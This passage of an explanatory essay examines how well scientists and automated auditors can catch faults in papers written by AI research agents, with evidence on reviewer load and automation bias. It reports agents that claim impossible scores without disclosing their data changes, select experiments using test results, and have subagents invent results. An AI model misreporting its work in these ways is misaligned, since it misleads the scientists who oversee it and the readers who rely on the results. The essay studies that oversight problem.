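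Neither system trained on the test data. But in five of its 20 runs, Sakana's system reported scores above the ceiling, including three of 100%. In those runs it had used only part of the data it was given or had generated a new dataset. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two of its 20 runs. Neither of the resulting papers mentioned this, and some of the papers by Sakana's system didn't either. Luo and colleagues could recognise the impossible scores because they had planted the wrong labels themselves. An ordinary reader would see only an excellent result and would have to open the code to learn which data it came from.

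Both systems were also prone to selective reporting. They choose which experiment to develop or write up by scoring several candidates, and the scoring step has access to the test results. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidates and reversed their test scores, so that the one with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. Sakana's system never picked that candidate before the reversal but picked it 49% of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

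Reporting only the best of many results can make luck look like a finding. Suppose 20 useless methods each guess the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions. They will average 50 right answers, but the best will typically get about 59. A paper that reports only the best one seems to describe a modest success, and the other 19 appear only in the logs.

Luo and colleagues then measured how much the logs and code help. They gave a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, 200 research projects for each of four faults. Half of the projects had the fault, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

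| Fault | What would reveal it | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of test datasets | The datasets that the system passed over | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | The code that separates training and test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misleading choice of measures | The original plan and the unreported scores | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selective reporting | The discarded runs | 53.5% | 70.0% |

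The model was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, which is hardly better than chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. With the logs and code, it caught 78% of the faulty projects but also wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones.

At these rates, having a model read only the paper is of little use. Suppose that a scientist thinks there is a 20% chance that her agent's paper has one of these faults. Her estimate should rise to 21% if the model reports a fault and fall to 19% if it doesn't, a change that would rarely alter anyone's decision. If the model also reads the logs and code, her estimate should rise to 39% or fall to 7%. A 39% chance of a serious fault is a good reason to delay a paper.

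The auditor was a language model from 2025, and a human specialist might do better. Luo and colleagues had to plant some of the faults, including the data leakage, because the systems rarely or never produced them. Planted faults may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

Omissions are hard to see even in plain text. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) describes a review that a model wrote from an assigned set of papers. The review seemed competent at first, but it left out eleven of them. The researchers could discover this because they had the list of assigned papers.

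### What experts found in two agents' papers

Specialists who know the question well enough can still find serious faults by reading the manuscript. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS and gave the central question of each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

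One question was how to detect that a model for tabular data has become less accurate because the new data differ from the old. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent recommended another detector instead, which he recognised as more or less a copy of earlier methods. He also noticed that the main text and the appendix described the detector's alarm differently. A careful reader can spot that contradiction, but needs the code to tell which description is true.

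The other question was whether one can split a language model's personality into separate traits and control each one. The agent trained models on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, and then measured the trait mainly by counting typical words. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute pointed out that this might be circular, since a model trained on cheerful words will produce cheerful words. He also thought the agent had hand-picked its five traits, and he found the writing so full of qualifications that it obscured what the agent had done.

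Nguyen and Africa could see all this because they and their coauthors had spent months on the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues write that this kind of grading takes experts days, which is why they covered only two papers. A scientist who gives an agent a question she has never worked on wouldn't have months of prior work to draw on.

Other members of the team reviewed the logs and all of the code. They found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data to get a better result. Five times, a subagent (a helper given a task by the main agent) invented or misreported a result. The main agent caught all five because it had been instructed to double-check the subagents' work. So the worst faults were in the reasoning, where a knowledgeable reader could see them, rather than in the procedures that Luo and colleagues studied.

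Two papers are too few to tell which kind of fault is more common. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Most importantly, they had nothing to gain from the agent's work being published. A supervising scientist does, so the study is better evidence that experts can find such faults than that supervisors will look for them.

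### When output doubles and reviewers don't

Software companies have already faced large amounts of AI-written work that people are supposed to approve. Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer.

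The average active developer at one company went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
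| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many without a comment. The total had grown so much that the company as a whole commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before. The number that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

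An approval without a comment isn't necessarily a rubber stamp, since a reviewer may read a change carefully and find nothing to say. Reviewers also don't seem to have been more lenient with the AI's work. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as the others. The AI-labelled pull requests drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion. Human review seems to have declined because there was too much to read, rather than because people trusted the AI more than their colleagues.

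It is unclear whether the code got worse. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, and bug fixes didn't become especially common after AI-written changes. Perhaps the automated reviews caught the defects that people no longer looked for, and the company had delegated sensibly. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and that the growing volume of changes dilutes them.

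The comparison with science is imperfect. A company can undo a bad change within hours, and this one deliberately let software approve some changes, so its reviewers had less to fear from a mistake than an author does from a retraction. But reviewing was part of their job, and most pull requests are much shorter than a paper. A scientist whose agent doubles her output has no additional reviewers unless she recruits coauthors.

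### Deferring to the machine

Even people who do check the machine's answer may give it too much weight and discount evidence against it. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. Someone may follow a wrong recommendation, or overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm.

Experience only partly protects people from accepting wrong AI suggestions. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

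The radiologists could have caught every error by looking at the image in front of them. However, the experimenters had simulated the AI and no patient's health depended on the answers, so the fall in a real clinic could be smaller.

Some researchers use a stricter measure, which *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) takes from an earlier review. It counts only cases in which someone first judged correctly and then switched to the machine's wrong answer. A radiologist can form an opinion before she sees the machine's suggestion, but a scientist who first learns of a result from the agent's report has no earlier judgement to give up, unless she wrote down beforehand what she expected to find.

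People also defer more to AI when checking takes more effort. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated material with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, similarly links deference to how hard an answer is to verify. This is a concern for agent-produced papers because their most serious faults may be in thousands of lines of logs and code.

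The experiments most relevant to the fourth premise vary how much people have to answer for. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in flight scenarios where the automated systems sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect on it. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors.

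Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, also report, from studies of two groups of people, that a sense of accountability reduced the bias. A spillover penalty, like the accountability that the experimenters imposed on the pilots, comes from outside. If only a person's own sense of responsibility matters, the penalty would have to create that sense to work. But the pilots who felt responsible may have checked more simply because careful people do both. It is also hard to make professional pilots much more accountable than they already are, so the experiment may have changed too little to produce an effect.

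Some evidence suggests that people check AI advice more carefully when they have a stake in the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares nine studies that found automation bias with four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and often had no knowledge of the task. All four studies that didn't find the bias tested experts on tasks from their own work. Three of the studies that found the bias also did this, but the bias was much weaker. The researchers suggest that many participants in the other studies had no reason to review the AI's advice properly.

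This result is the most encouraging one for people who hope that concern for reputation will lead scientists to check AI-generated work. But the experts had more knowledge than the online workers as well as more at stake, and knowledge alone could explain why they caught more errors. A trial registered as *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* should better separate the effects of knowledge and stakes, because it varies how accountable people are for an AI tool's errors while they forecast product demand. It runs until December 2027 and has no results yet.

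Researchers could run a similar experiment with scientists. They could plant known faults in agent-produced papers, give the papers to scientists along with the logs and code, and tell half of the scientists that their names would appear on a public list of approvals. They could then record which files each scientist opened and which planted faults each one found, to measure who checked and how well.

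### Cheaper ways to check

If scientists skip checks because checking takes too long, quicker checks could achieve more than heavier penalties. Mathematics has made the most progress on this, because Lean can verify a proof so that the scientist only has to read the formal statement. In the earlier example, a check was worth eight hours of the scientist's time, so she would skip a 40-hour reading of the proof but would do a two-hour reading of the statement.

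No program can certify an experiment in this way, but software can help decide which papers need a closer look. Suppose a scientist has 100 agent-produced papers, 20 of them faulty, and an automated auditor that performs as well as the one Luo and colleagues tested. With the logs and code, it would flag about 40 papers, including 16 of the faulty ones. Checking only those at 40 hours each would take 1,600 hours instead of 4,000, but four faulty papers would go unchecked. With the papers alone, it would flag 45, of which nine would be faulty, the same number she would expect if she picked 45 at random.

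Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require the full logs and code with every paper an agent produces. This rule would also help the supervising scientist, who would have to make sure the agent kept its discarded runs.

AI reviewers can also find faults that people miss. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 expert scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct. But a panel of three AI reviewers made only about half of the specific criticisms that human reviewers made, and the AI reviewers repeated one another far more than the humans did. A scientist who adds more AI reviewers may therefore get the same advice several times.

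At least some researchers don't simply defer to AI-written reviews. The AI conference AAAI tried such reviews in its 2026 round and then surveyed authors and reviewers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 53.9% found the AI reviews useful, but 49.4% thought the reviews missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. The survey didn't cover how people check AI output before they sign it, and no survey of supervising scientists seems to have covered that either.

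In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents had access to AI reviews of their drafts, which contained many of the criticisms that human experts later made. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but the agents mostly added caveats and finished the papers anyway. A supervising scientist could have read those reviews in perhaps half an hour and would have had good reason to stop both papers. However, one of the outside reviewing tools had recommended accepting early drafts, and a scientist keen to publish could have relied on it instead.
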